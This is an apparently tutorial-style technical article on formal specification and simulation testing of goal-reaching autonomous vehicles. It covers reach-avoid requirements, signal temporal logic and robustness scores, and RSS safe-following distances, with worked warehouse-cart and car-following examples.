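# Specifying and Testing Safety Constraints for Goal-Reaching Autonomous Vehicles in Simulation

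## What must a goal-reaching vehicle do, and what makes a requirement formal?

A goal-reaching autonomous vehicle drives itself to a place that someone has chosen. Driverless taxis, delivery robots and the carts that move stock around warehouses all do this. The vehicle must also avoid collisions, finish before its battery runs out, and not spend too long in places where it could be harmed or cause harm. Engineers test much of this in simulation first. A simulator is a program that computes how a vehicle and its surroundings move, so a crash damages nothing and engineers can replay it as often as they like.

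Judging a simulated run requires a statement of what the vehicle was supposed to do. People usually write this statement in ordinary language ("drive carefully", "don't run out of power"), which a computer cannot check directly. A specification is a requirement written precisely enough for a computer to check the record of any run against it.

### The loop and the record it leaves

At each moment, the state of the simulated world includes the vehicle's position, speed and remaining charge, and the positions of obstacles. The vehicle gets only an observation of this state through its sensors, which may be noisy or incomplete. The controller (many papers say "policy") is the rule that picks the next action from what the vehicle observes. An engineer may write this rule, or a learning algorithm may produce it. The simulator computes the next state from the current state and the action, and the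 loop repeats. A trajectory is the record of states and actions over one run, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

Most simulations also include disturbances, meaning whatever the vehicle does not control. The Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as examples. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) holds the controller and the simulated environment fixed, so the sequence of disturbances alone determines the trajectory. Engineers can therefore replay a simulated failure by feeding in the same sequence again.

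The usual mathematical model of the loop is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, the actions available in each, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads next to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Modellers therefore have to put everything that matters into the state. If they matter, this includes the battery's charge and a yes-or-no entry for whether the vehicle has already hit something and driven on. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that added this kind of yes-or-no entry.

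An MDP also attaches numbers to steps. A reward scores what the designer wants, such as arriving. A cost charges for what the designer wants to limit: the energy a step uses, say, or 1 for every step in a dangerous place and 0 elsewhere. Costs add up over the run. (In a constrained MDP, the controller collects as much reward as it can while its expected total cost stays under a set limit.)

For example, a cart crosses a warehouse floor, passes one obstacle and heads for a loading point. The simulator records the cart's state six times, one second apart, with five moves between the records.

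| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the obstacle (m) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Distance to the goal (m) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| In the restricted zone (1 = yes) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Energy used by the move to the next instant (units) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | – |

The cart must stay at least 0.5 m from the obstacle, and it arrives when it is within 0.3 m of the goal. Its five moves together may use at most 25 units of energy. It may cross the restricted zone of the floor but should not linger there. The six columns of the record could have come from a dozen lines of hand-written code or from a large neural network. Checking the record against the requirements does not require knowing how the controller works.

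### From wording to specification

Traffic law is an obvious source of requirements, but its ordinary wording is far from a specification. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the duty to drive with "reasonable care". On a driving test, a human examiner interprets the rules and watches for breaches, but software has no such judgement to rely on. The paper also describes a project that formalised some German overtaking rules in logic. One rule said that a driver changing lanes must not endanger any road user coming up behind, so the researchers had to decide what "endanger" meant before they could write any logic.

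The cart needs the same treatment on a smaller scale. "Keep clear of the obstacle" becomes "at every recorded instant, the distance to the obstacle is at least 0.5 m". Anyone who checks this against the same table must reach the same answer, and so must a computer. But that precision doesn't make 0.5 m the right distance, because someone chose the number, and a bad choice would be just as checkable.

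Some requirements are precise but still can't be checked from one trajectory. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a grid in the fewest possible steps. Its record shows whether it arrived and how many steps it took, but not whether a shorter route existed, because that depends on runs the robot didn't make. Similarly, the table is enough to check "use at most 25 units" but not "use as little energy as possible".

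### Why safety alone is not enough

A safety requirement is that something bad never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard formal definition of liveness, the counterpart of safety, alongside a formal definition of safety. A requirement is a safety requirement if every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy it, so the violation happens at an identifiable point. Avoiding collisions meets this definition, and so does staying within an energy budget, because using less energy later does not restore what the cart has already used.

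A goal requirement says that something good eventually happens. Computer scientists call this liveness, and Alpern and Schneider define it by the absence of any point of no return: every finite stretch, however unpromising, has at least one continuation in which the good thing occurs. A cart that has driven in circles for an hour has not yet violated "eventually arrive". (The definition concerns what the requirement itself rules out. A particular cart may well be stuck for good.)

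To prove a safety requirement, the prover looks for a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove that the vehicle reaches its goal, the prover looks for a quantity, such as the number of grid squares left to cross, that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

In practice, most goal requirements have a deadline, and the deadline makes them safety requirements by the strict definition. For example, a 60-second record without an arrival is enough to refute "arrive within 60 seconds". Corso and colleagues list a rule of this type, getting within 10 feet of the goal inside 100 seconds, among their examples of safety properties. It still makes sense to classify these requirements as goals, because a vehicle that starts away from its goal cannot satisfy them by standing still.

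A cart that never leaves its starting point can meet every requirement except reaching its goal. It stays 2.0 m from the obstacle, spends no energy on moving and never enters the restricted zone. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "passive safety" for a system that remains safe as long as it takes no action. Many vehicles have this property in a warehouse bay but not on a road. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that driverless Waymo taxis ran out of charge over the holiday and blocked traffic in San Francisco. A car stranded in a traffic lane may have hit nothing, but it has not reached its destination and it obstructs other vehicles.

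Telling the controller to arrive as often as it can, subject to a limit on risk, does not always fix this, as a three-state example from Omidi and colleagues shows. From the start state, the vehicle can wait or make an attempt. In one setting of their numbers, an attempt leaves the vehicle where it was with probability 0.9, takes it to the goal with probability 0.09, and takes it into the state it must avoid with probability 0.01. The designer tolerates at most a 9% chance of ever entering the bad state.

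Some controllers apply the same rule on every visit to the start state. The rule may be random, but its odds don't change between visits. If it gives any chance of an attempt, the vehicle eventually leaves the start state and has a 10% chance of ending in the bad state, which is over the limit. Such a controller can stay within the limit only by never making an attempt, so the highest chance of arrival it can achieve within the limit is zero.

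A controller with memory does much better. It makes one random choice at the start: with probability 0.9 it keeps attempting until it leaves, and otherwise it waits forever. Its chance of ending in the bad state is 0.9 × 0.1, or exactly 9%, and its chance of arriving is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Omidi and colleagues prove that, for suitable numbers, the gap between the two kinds of controller can be made arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points. One vehicle in ten still never sets off, so staying parked can be a correct solution even when the problem's author wanted the vehicle to arrive.

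A reach-avoid requirement is that the vehicle enter a goal set of states without first entering an unsafe set. The typical case is moving from A to B without hitting anything. The requirement has a safety half (no unsafe state before the goal) and a liveness half (the vehicle eventually reaches the goal). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of a run splits into a safety part and a liveness part in this way, so no further kind of requirement is needed.

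Researchers often add a deadline and a probability. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) concerns the starting states from which a system can reach the target before the unsafe set, within a fixed time, with more than a given probability. In any version, it matters whether the vehicle must stay safe after it arrives. The plain definition requires nothing more once the vehicle enters the goal set, so a cart that arrives early and then rolls back into the obstacle still satisfies it. Sogokon and colleagues also give a stricter form that rules this out by requiring the vehicle to stay safe for the whole period.

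### Testing, searching, proving, monitoring

Engineers can do four different things with a specification, and people sometimes say "verified" without making clear which one they mean.

They can test by running the simulator under a selection of conditions and checking each trajectory. If a run breaks a safety requirement, the vehicle does not meet that requirement, at least in simulation. A passing run shows only that the vehicle met the requirement in that run. Corso and colleagues say that confidence grows as more runs find no failure. That is reasonable, but it is harder to say how much confidence should grow, and the Stanford AI Lab lists this as an open question.

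Testers can also search for failures, which researchers call falsification. An algorithm picks disturbances to try to make the vehicle break its specification, for example by having a pedestrian step out at the worst moment. A successful search produces a concrete counterexample that an engineer can replay and study. The counterexample shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. To find the most likely failure or estimate the overall chance of failing, testers also need a model of how likely each disturbance is. If the search finds nothing, the vehicle may be good or the search may have been poor. Falsification works only for requirements that a finite run can violate. No simulation, however long, can show a violation of "eventually arrive" with no deadline. Showing one requires an argument about what the vehicle will keep doing after the simulation ends.

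A proof covers every run that a mathematical model allows, including those nobody thought to try. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls this a worst-case guarantee. It is the strongest of the four conclusions and the hardest to get. For models with finitely many discrete states, software can often do the whole check automatically. For continuous motion, Sogokon and colleagues explain, tools cannot in practice compute exactly which states a vehicle might reach, so they compute a larger set that is certain to include them all. If that set stays clear of the obstacle, the vehicle in the model is safe, but if it touches the obstacle, the vehicle may or may not be safe.

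A proof also depends on the accuracy of its model. In one project that Sogokon and colleagues describe, researchers checked an unmanned aircraft's control system against three passages from the UK's Rules of the Air, some 15,000 words long. If their model had misrepresented the aircraft, the proof would still have been valid, but it would not have shown that the real aircraft followed the rules. Simulation has the same weakness. Farrell and colleagues describe a study of a robot arm for catching space debris in which some of the 20 requirements seemed satisfied in simulation but ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

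Monitoring, or runtime verification, checks the actual system as it runs, so it does not need a model of everything that might occur, and the vehicle can respond to a violation during the mission. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a case similar to the warehouse cart, in which researchers monitored the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human operator during a robotics competition in a simulated warehouse. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) rates monitoring as a significant improvement in assurance over testing alone, but acknowledges that it is not a proof made in advance. Monitoring can also detect a violation too late for the vehicle to prevent harm, as when a monitor reports a collision only at impact. *IDDMBSE* (2026), which proposes an engineering method for autonomous systems, combines proof, testing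 and monitoring because models for proof quickly lose fidelity, tests cannot guarantee that faults are absent, and monitoring alone cannot constrain the design.

The requirement determines what a monitor can conclude partway through a run. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses three verdicts. A requirement is definitely true if every possible continuation satisfies it, definitely false if none does, and otherwise unknown. Two seconds into the cart's run, both "never come within 0.5 m of the obstacle" and "eventually arrive" are unknown. A reading of 0.4 m from the obstacle would immediately make the obstacle requirement definitely false. The reading at five seconds, 0.2 m from the goal, makes the arrival requirement definitely true. But no finite record can make the obstacle requirement definitely true if the cart keeps operating, because the cart could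 still come too close later.

Some requirements never get a verdict, such as "whenever the battery runs low, the cart eventually reaches a charger". The battery may still run low later, and a cart that has not yet reached a charger may still reach one, so the verdict stays unknown however long the monitor runs. Similarly, without a deadline, a monitor that receives only the parked cart's trajectory can never report that the cart has failed to arrive.

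## How is "reach the goal without a collision" written as a formula?

The cart's task, "never collide, and arrive in time", is two requirements joined by "and". Researchers often write requirements like this in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating what measured quantities must do over time. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research on self-driving cars and finds that STL was the preferred logic for writing road rules.

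### From the sentence to the formula

The first step is to choose quantities that the simulator can measure. For the cart, let o be the distance to the obstacle and g the distance to the goal, both in metres.

This choice is harder for a vehicle with a length and a width, because "distance" could be measured from its centre or from its nearest corner. In *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for driving software, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) use the vehicle's whole outline. The outline must never overlap another vehicle's, and the vehicle has arrived when all of it is inside the target region. They also tried checking only the vehicle's centre for a rule about keeping to the correct side of the road. This changed which of two drives the full set of rules favoured in 69 pairs, and agreement with people's judgements of the better drive fell from 80.97% to 78.95%.

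Next come the thresholds. The cart's are 0.5 m for the obstacle and 0.3 m for the goal, which gives two statements, o ≥ 0.5 and g ≤ 0.3. Each is either true or false at any instant. The author then fixes a time window, here the five seconds of the recorded run, and says how each statement must hold within it. The obstacle statement must hold always (□) and the goal statement eventually (◇). With ∧ for "and", the whole requirement is:

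□[0,5] (o ≥ 0.5) ∧ ◇[0,5] (g ≤ 0.3)

The formula means that the cart stays at least 0.5 m from the obstacle from 0 to 5 seconds and is within 0.3 m of the goal at least once in that time. Many papers write G ("globally") for the box and F ("in the future") for the diamond. *Safety Verification and Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2022) uses a formula of the same shape to steer a simulated car, which must always be outside the obstacle's region and eventually be inside the goal's region.

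A third operator, until (U), gives a slightly different requirement:

(o ≥ 0.5) U[0,5] (g ≤ 0.3)

Here the cart must arrive within five seconds and keep its distance until it does. This is the plain reach-avoid requirement, which ends on arrival. The formula with "always" is stricter because the cart must keep its distance for the whole period.

"Until" suits manoeuvres that have a natural end. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a left turn across oncoming traffic. The junction is divided into numbered cells, and the autonomous car and the oncoming vehicle must not both occupy cell 4 until the car reaches cell 9.

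STL grew out of two older logics, linear temporal logic and metric temporal logic. Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic in 1977 as a way to specify what programs should do. Linear temporal logic, the version that robotics researchers use most, already has "always", "eventually" and "until", but it deals only with the order of events, so it can express "eventually arrive" but not "arrive within five seconds". Metric temporal logic, which dates from 1990, adds time windows to the operators. Its basic statements are still plain propositions such as "the vehicle has stopped", and someone has to decide separately when each is true. In *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, Maler and Ničković (2004) created STL by adding numerical signals to a restricted form of metric temporal logic, so that a formula can directly include a comparison like o ≥ 0.5.

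### When a formula is true

Every STL formula is either a basic comparison or a combination of smaller formulas. In the usual notation, where φ and ψ stand for any formulas and s for the state, the grammar is:

φ ::= true | f(s) ≥ c | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | □[a,b] φ | ◇[a,b] φ | φ U[a,b] ψ

The function f selects or computes the measured quantity, and c is the threshold. An upper limit fits the same pattern, since g ≤ 0.3 is the same as −g ≥ −0.3. Each form of formula has a short rule for deciding whether it is true at time t.

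| Formula | True at time t when |
|---|---|
| f(s) ≥ c | the quantity f is at least c at time t |
| ¬φ ("not") | φ is false at time t |
| φ ∧ ψ ("and") | φ and ψ are both true at time t |
| □[a,b] φ ("always") | φ is true at every instant from t + a to t + b |
| ◇[a,b] φ ("eventually") | φ is true at one or more instants from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ ("until") | ψ is true at some instant t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ is true at every instant from t to t′ |

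The grammar has more operators than it needs. "Eventually φ" can be written as "true until φ", and "always φ" as "not eventually not φ". "Or" and "if … then" can be written using "not" and "and".

The position of a "not" can change what a formula forbids. Corso and colleagues give a formula for keeping two aircraft apart, □ ¬(h < 500 ∧ v < 100), where h and v are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. It allows the aircraft to be close in one direction but never in both at once. An author who mistakenly negated each comparison separately would write □ (h ≥ 500 ∧ v ≥ 100), which forbids one aircraft from passing directly over another, even with 10,000 feet between them.

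Definitions of "φ until ψ" differ on whether φ must still hold at the instant ψ becomes true. The linear temporal logic that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues define requires φ to hold only before that instant. The STL definition that Parameshwaran and Wang use, also used in the table above, requires φ to hold at that instant too. A cart that first gets within 0.3 m of the goal at the same moment as it comes too close to the obstacle would pass under the first definition and fail under the second.

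Time windows are measured from the instant at which the formula is evaluated, so operators can be nested. In a later paper, Maler and Ničković describe a requirement on an electrical signal x: when a trigger switches on, the size of x must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. The main part of this requirement is ◇[0,600] □[0,300] (|x| < 1), evaluated when the trigger switches on. Parameshwaran and Wang calculate how long a record such a formula needs by adding the upper ends of the nested windows, which here gives 900 time units after the trigger. Five seconds are enough for the cart's formula because its two operators are not nested.

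The formula is true for the cart because all six recorded values of o are at least 0.5 and g is 0.2 at the last instant. Maler and Ničković designed STL for continuous signals, but the cart's record has six instants, one second apart. "Every instant" therefore means every recorded instant, and o could have dropped below 0.5 m between two of them. Shorter steps make this less likely, and Parameshwaran and Wang use steps of 0.1 seconds for their simulated car.

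### By how much the cart passed

STL can also score a trajectory with a number, called robustness, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Unlike a true-or-false answer, this number distinguishes a comfortable pass from a narrow one. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) is the standard reference for real-valued signals.

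The robustness of f(s) ≥ c is f(s) − c, the margin by which the quantity clears its threshold. An upper limit reverses the subtraction, so the goal margin is 0.3 − g. "Not" changes the sign of the robustness. "And" takes the smaller of two values, because both conditions must hold, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" acts as an "and" over all the instants in the window, so it takes the minimum, while "eventually" acts as an "or" over them and takes the maximum.

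| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle margin, o − 0.5 (m) | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Goal margin, 0.3 − g (m) | −4.7 | −3.7 | −2.7 | −1.7 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

The smallest obstacle margin is 0.2, at 2 seconds. The largest goal margin is 0.1, at 5 seconds. The "and" takes the smaller of these, so the robustness of the whole run is 0.1.

"Until" combines both operations. For each possible arrival time, the rule takes the smaller of the goal margin at that time and the smallest obstacle margin up to that time, then keeps the largest result over all arrival times. At 4 seconds the result is −0.7, the smaller of −0.7 and 0.2. At 5 seconds it is 0.1, the smaller of 0.1 and 0.2. The largest result is again 0.1, so the two formulas agree for this run.

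Changing one sample can change the answer, depending on which one it is:

- If the cart passes the obstacle at 0.55 m instead of 0.7 m, the obstacle margin at 2 seconds falls to 0.05, and so does the robustness. The run still passes, but the obstacle now determines the score.
- If it passes at 0.4 m, the margin is −0.1 and the run fails with a robustness of −0.1.
- If it stops 0.4 m from the goal instead of 0.2 m, the run also fails with −0.1, this time because the cart never arrived.
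- If its distance from the obstacle at 4 seconds is 0.9 m instead of 1.6 m, nothing changes, because that margin was not the smallest before and is not the smallest now.

If the computed robustness is at least 0.1 and every distance in the record is wrong by less than 0.1 m, the cart really did pass. Every margin is wrong by less than 0.1, and taking a minimum or a maximum cannot make the error larger, so the true robustness must still be above zero. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves a general result of this kind in the same way, starting from the basic comparisons and working outwards through the operators. A robustness of exactly zero does not settle whether the cart passed, because "at least 0.5" and "more than 0.5" give the same robustness but different verdicts.

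Designers can also make robustness a requirement on the controller. Parameshwaran and Wang's controller plans a few steps ahead, accepts only plans whose robustness stays above a chosen minimum, carries out the first step and then plans again. Others use robustness to guide a search for failures, or as the reward for a learning algorithm. Most of the problems with robustness arise because these uses depend much more on the size of its value.

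### Where the number misleads

Of the twelve margins in the cart's table, only one determined the score. The same is true of breaches. A cart that comes within 0.4 m of the obstacle for a single instant gets −0.1 for its obstacle requirement, and so does a cart that stays 0.4 m away for the entire run. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) makes the same point about two cars that must stay 2 m apart, where the score comes from the single state in which they are closest. (Plain STL also has no operator for the total time a condition holds, which *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds.)

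How much this matters depends on the task. Chang and colleagues normally score a clearance rule by its worst violation, but they also tried adding up all the violations. In their comparison with human judgements, this changed the favoured drive in only six pairs, and agreement with those judgements went from 80.97% to 80.92%. However, clearance ranked below collisions and road boundaries in their rules, so it often could not affect the outcome, which makes the result weak evidence about tasks where clearance is the main concern.

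The problem is more serious for learning algorithms, because they improve a controller through many small changes and need a score that reflects them. Suppose a cart stops 1 m from the goal, so its goal margin is −0.7. Widening its clearance from the obstacle is an improvement, but the score stays at −0.7. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) uses the term "shadow-lifting" for the property of rising with partial progress, which ordinary robustness lacks. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020) compares measures by how well they help algorithms learn and proposes a new class of measures for that purpose.

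The measured quantity can also stop increasing while the violation gets worse. Chang and colleagues first scored a car that leaves the drivable area by how much of the car is outside. That amount stops growing once the whole car is outside, so they added the square of the car's distance from the drivable area. They score a crash between vehicles by the kinetic energy the vehicles lose, rather than by a geometric margin.

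Units cause a different kind of error, because the minimum compares margins as bare numbers regardless of unit. The cart used 23 of its 25 units of energy, so a third requirement, limiting energy, would have a margin of 2. With distances in metres, the three margins are 0.2, 0.1 and 2, and the robustness is 0.1, set by the goal. With distances in centimetres, they are 20, 10 and 2, and the robustness is 2, set by the energy. The verdict is the same either way, but a designer trying to raise the score would work on arrival in the first case and on energy in the second. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (Grover, Gupta and Křetínský, 2026) describes a robot that must stay 2,000 mm from a wall and above 18 degrees. Being 2 cm too close to the wall scores −20, which outweighs a 10-degree drop in temperature.

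Robustness gives each centimetre of margin the same weight, but equal margins may not be equally good, even when they are measured in the same unit. Grover and colleagues point out that straying 40 cm from the middle of a wide corridor is normal, while doing so in a passage with 50 cm to spare is close to a crash.

The 2023 survey by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describes a problem that can arise when a controller tries to maximize robustness. In their example, a rule against collisions takes priority over a rule about staying on the road. A car can increase its margin on the collision rule by getting as far as possible from other vehicles, and the easiest way to do that may be to drive off the road. Something similar can happen if the designer adds the scores of several rules together, since a large margin on one rule can offset a small violation of another.

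This particular fault comes from separating the requirements and then rewarding each one without limit. A single formula that joins them with "and" does not have it. If the vehicle leaves the road, the road margin is negative, so the minimum is negative too. The cart's formula is also capped. Because g cannot fall below zero, the goal margin cannot exceed 0.3, and a clearance of more than 0.8 m from the obstacle does not raise the minimum.

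### Repairs and what they cost

One family of repairs replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations, so that every margin has some influence on the score and an optimiser can follow its slope. A common smooth minimum of margins m₁ to mₙ is:

−(1/k) · ln(e^(−k·m₁) + … + e^(−k·mₙ))

The designer chooses k, and a larger k brings the result closer to the true minimum. For the cart's six obstacle margins, k = 10 gives 0.187, close to the true value of 0.2. With k = 1 the result is −0.99, even though the cart never came too close to an obstacle. The approximation is never above the true minimum, so no bad run will pass, although some good runs may fail.

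The matching smooth maximum errs upwards, which is worse. Suppose a cart stops 0.31 m from the goal and sits there for three recorded instants, each with a margin of −0.01. With k = 10, the smooth maximum is about +0.10, so a cart that never arrived passes. A measure is sound if a positive score guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the formula, so this one is not sound. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) restores soundness by replacing the smooth maximum with a weighted average of the margins, which can never exceed the largest margin. Some good runs still get negative scores, and this problem disappears only as k grows without limit. But a very large k brings back the abrupt changes that the smoothing was meant to remove.

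Averaging deals more directly with the worst-instant problem. A measure called arithmetic-geometric mean robustness replaces the minimum and maximum with averages. When a run breaches an "always" requirement, the measure averages the breaches over the whole window and counts the other instants as zero. In a window of six instants, one breach of 0.1 m scores about −0.017 and six score −0.1, while ordinary robustness gives −0.1 in both cases. The measure is sound, but *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* notes that it is not smooth everywhere. Its score also no longer corresponds directly to distance, so −0.017 does not show that the cart came 10 cm too close. In a record of 600 instants, the same breach would score about −0.00017. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024) combines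 smoothing and averaging in one measure.

When the margins have different units, the simplest fix is to divide each margin by the range of its quantity, but Corso and colleagues warn that the designer may not know these ranges in advance. The designer can also weight the margins. Multiplying the cart's goal margin by 4 raises it to 0.4, while the obstacle margin stays at 0.2, so the obstacle now determines the score. Positive weights never turn a pass into a failure, but someone has to choose them, and the result is no longer a distance in metres. Grover and colleagues note that weighted logics express preferences between parts of a formula, not about where the vehicle should go.

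*Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) bases the score on a model that predicts what the vehicle will do. The score is smooth and sound, and it rises with the probability that the vehicle will satisfy the requirement, which puts distances and speeds on a common scale. However, according to the paper, new requirements or new data may need careful design of the prediction model and its inputs.

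Wongpiromsarn and colleagues score only violations, to stop a car from leaving the road to get a bigger margin. Their measure adds up the time spent in unsafe states and the number of unsafe moves between states, so a controller gains nothing by exceeding a rule it already meets. But two runs that meet a rule by 1 cm and by 2 m get the same score, and so do a slight breach and a serious one that last equally long.

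Grover and colleagues replace the thresholds themselves with a preferred path and an acceptable spread around it at each moment, wide in an open corridor and narrow beside an obstacle. The person writing the formula can specify both, or software can learn them from recordings of people making the same manoeuvre. The scores then reflect how people actually move, so they depend on whose movements were recorded. The method is at an early stage because Grover and colleagues describe their algorithms as naive and have built only a prototype of the learning part.

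## How much distance must a moving vehicle keep?

The cart's obstacle rule, o ≥ 0.5, does not depend on the cart's speed. Suppose a cart drives straight at the obstacle at 2 m/s, cannot swerve, and can slow by at most 1 m/s every second. It needs 2 m to stop. At 1.5 m away, it still satisfies the rule with 1 m to spare, but the controller can no longer prevent a crash. Even if the cart brakes fully from that point, it breaks the rule after about 0.6 seconds and hits the obstacle after 1 second, still moving at 1 m/s. A rule that only forbids the cart from overlapping the obstacle is even weaker.

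### States in which braking is already too late

In an unavoidable-collision state, every action available to the vehicle leads to a collision. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, illustrate this with a vehicle that must stop at or before a critical position, such as a traffic light or the back of another car. They plot position against speed and divide the plane into three regions. In the forbidden states, the vehicle is past the critical position and still moving. In the inadmissible states, it has not yet passed the critical position but can no longer stop in time. In the admissible states, the controller can still guarantee a stop in time.

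If the brakes slow the vehicle at a constant rate b, the boundary is easy to find. A vehicle with speed v takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). Its state is admissible if that is no more than the distance left between its position x and the critical position x_c:

v²/(2b) ≤ x_c − x

A vehicle that decelerates at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 m to stop from 10 m/s and 25 m from 20 m/s, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance.

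This condition uses only the vehicle's present speed and position to determine whether it will be able to stop, so a computer can check it at any instant. If the condition holds now and the vehicle brakes, it still holds at the next instant, as a safety proof requires. A controller that makes decisions only at intervals must also allow for the vehicle's motion before the next decision. For example, a vehicle at 10 m/s that might accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.1 seconds before its next decision needs about 7.5 m instead of 6.25 m. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore include the interval in their models. They verified several controller designs and found that subtle changes in the decision logic could create dangerous edge cases.

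### Following another car

When the obstacle is a car in front, the critical position moves, and another driver controls it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a rule for this case as part of a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They accept that a car can guarantee it will never be in a collision only by staying in the parking lot. On a busy motorway, for example, a car in the middle lane cannot escape if the cars around it close in. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a collision, given reasonable assumptions about other drivers. It is one attempt to make the legal duty of "reasonable care" precise.

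For two cars in a single lane, RSS assumes that the front car may brake at any moment, but no harder than a set limit, and that it does not reverse. The rear car may take up to ρ seconds to react, may accelerate in the meantime, and then brakes at no less than a set rate. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The reaction time ρ is 0.5 seconds, the rear car's acceleration a is at most 2 m/s², its braking b is at least 4 m/s², and the front car's braking B is at most 8 m/s². The required gap follows from the worst case:

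1. While reacting, the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² = 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m.
2. Its speed is now v_r + a·ρ = 21 m/s, and it needs another (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) = 441/8 = 55.125 m to stop.
3. The front car, braking as hard as RSS assumes it can, stops after v_f²/(2B) = 400/16 = 25 m.
4. The gap must cover the difference, 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 m.

That is about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s. In general, the required gap d is:

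d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B))

The calculation compares only the places where the cars stop, so the proof must also show that they do not touch earlier. Because the front car brakes harder, it is the slower car after their speeds match, and the gap then shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, stresses that this argument depends on b being smaller than B. Without that condition, the formula can allow a collision. Suppose the rear car reacts instantly and brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s, while the front car brakes at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s. Both need 25 m to stop, so the formula gives a required gap of zero, but a rear car that close would hit the front car almost at once.

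*Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 case study, also proved this part of RSS safe using KeYmaera X, software for checking proofs about systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions.

The required gap depends heavily on the assumed limits. Each row below changes one assumption in the example.

| Changed assumption | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 |
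| The front car can stop instantly | 65.4 |
| The rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 |
| The rear car takes 1 second to react | 56.5 |
| The rear car does not accelerate while reacting | 35.0 |

A car closer than 40.4 m may still be able to avoid a collision. At 30 m it breaks the rule, but it can stop in time, less comfortably, if its brakes can manage 6 m/s². The rear car is not necessarily at fault either, because another car may have pulled into the gap. Under RSS, this situation is dangerous and requires a "proper response". Within ρ seconds, the rear car must start braking at b or harder and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It must not set off while the gap is still too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction, from one safe moment to the next, that a car that always responds this way never hits the car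 in front, provided the front car stays within its assumed limits.

The rule can be written in STL, the logic used for the cart's formula. Let m be the actual gap minus d. Requiring m ≥ 0 at all times would be too strict, since it would count a violation whenever another driver cut in. The braking part of the response is:

□ ( □[0,0.5] (m < 0) → ◇[0.5,0.5] (a_r ≤ −4 ∨ v_r = 0) )

Here a_r is the rear car's acceleration, → means "if … then" and ∨ means "or". If the gap stays too small for 0.5 seconds, the rear car must be stopped or braking at 4 m/s² or more at the end of that time. A second formula, □ (m < 0 → a_r ≤ 2), limits its acceleration in the meantime. The margin m depends on speed, unlike the cart's fixed 0.5 m.

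Testers can use such a specification to decide which simulated runs to examine. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) does this in Webots, a robot simulator. In one case, the car broke the RSS rules because of a vehicle on its left, while another vehicle driving close on its right caused no violation.

### Staying safe and still reaching the shoulder

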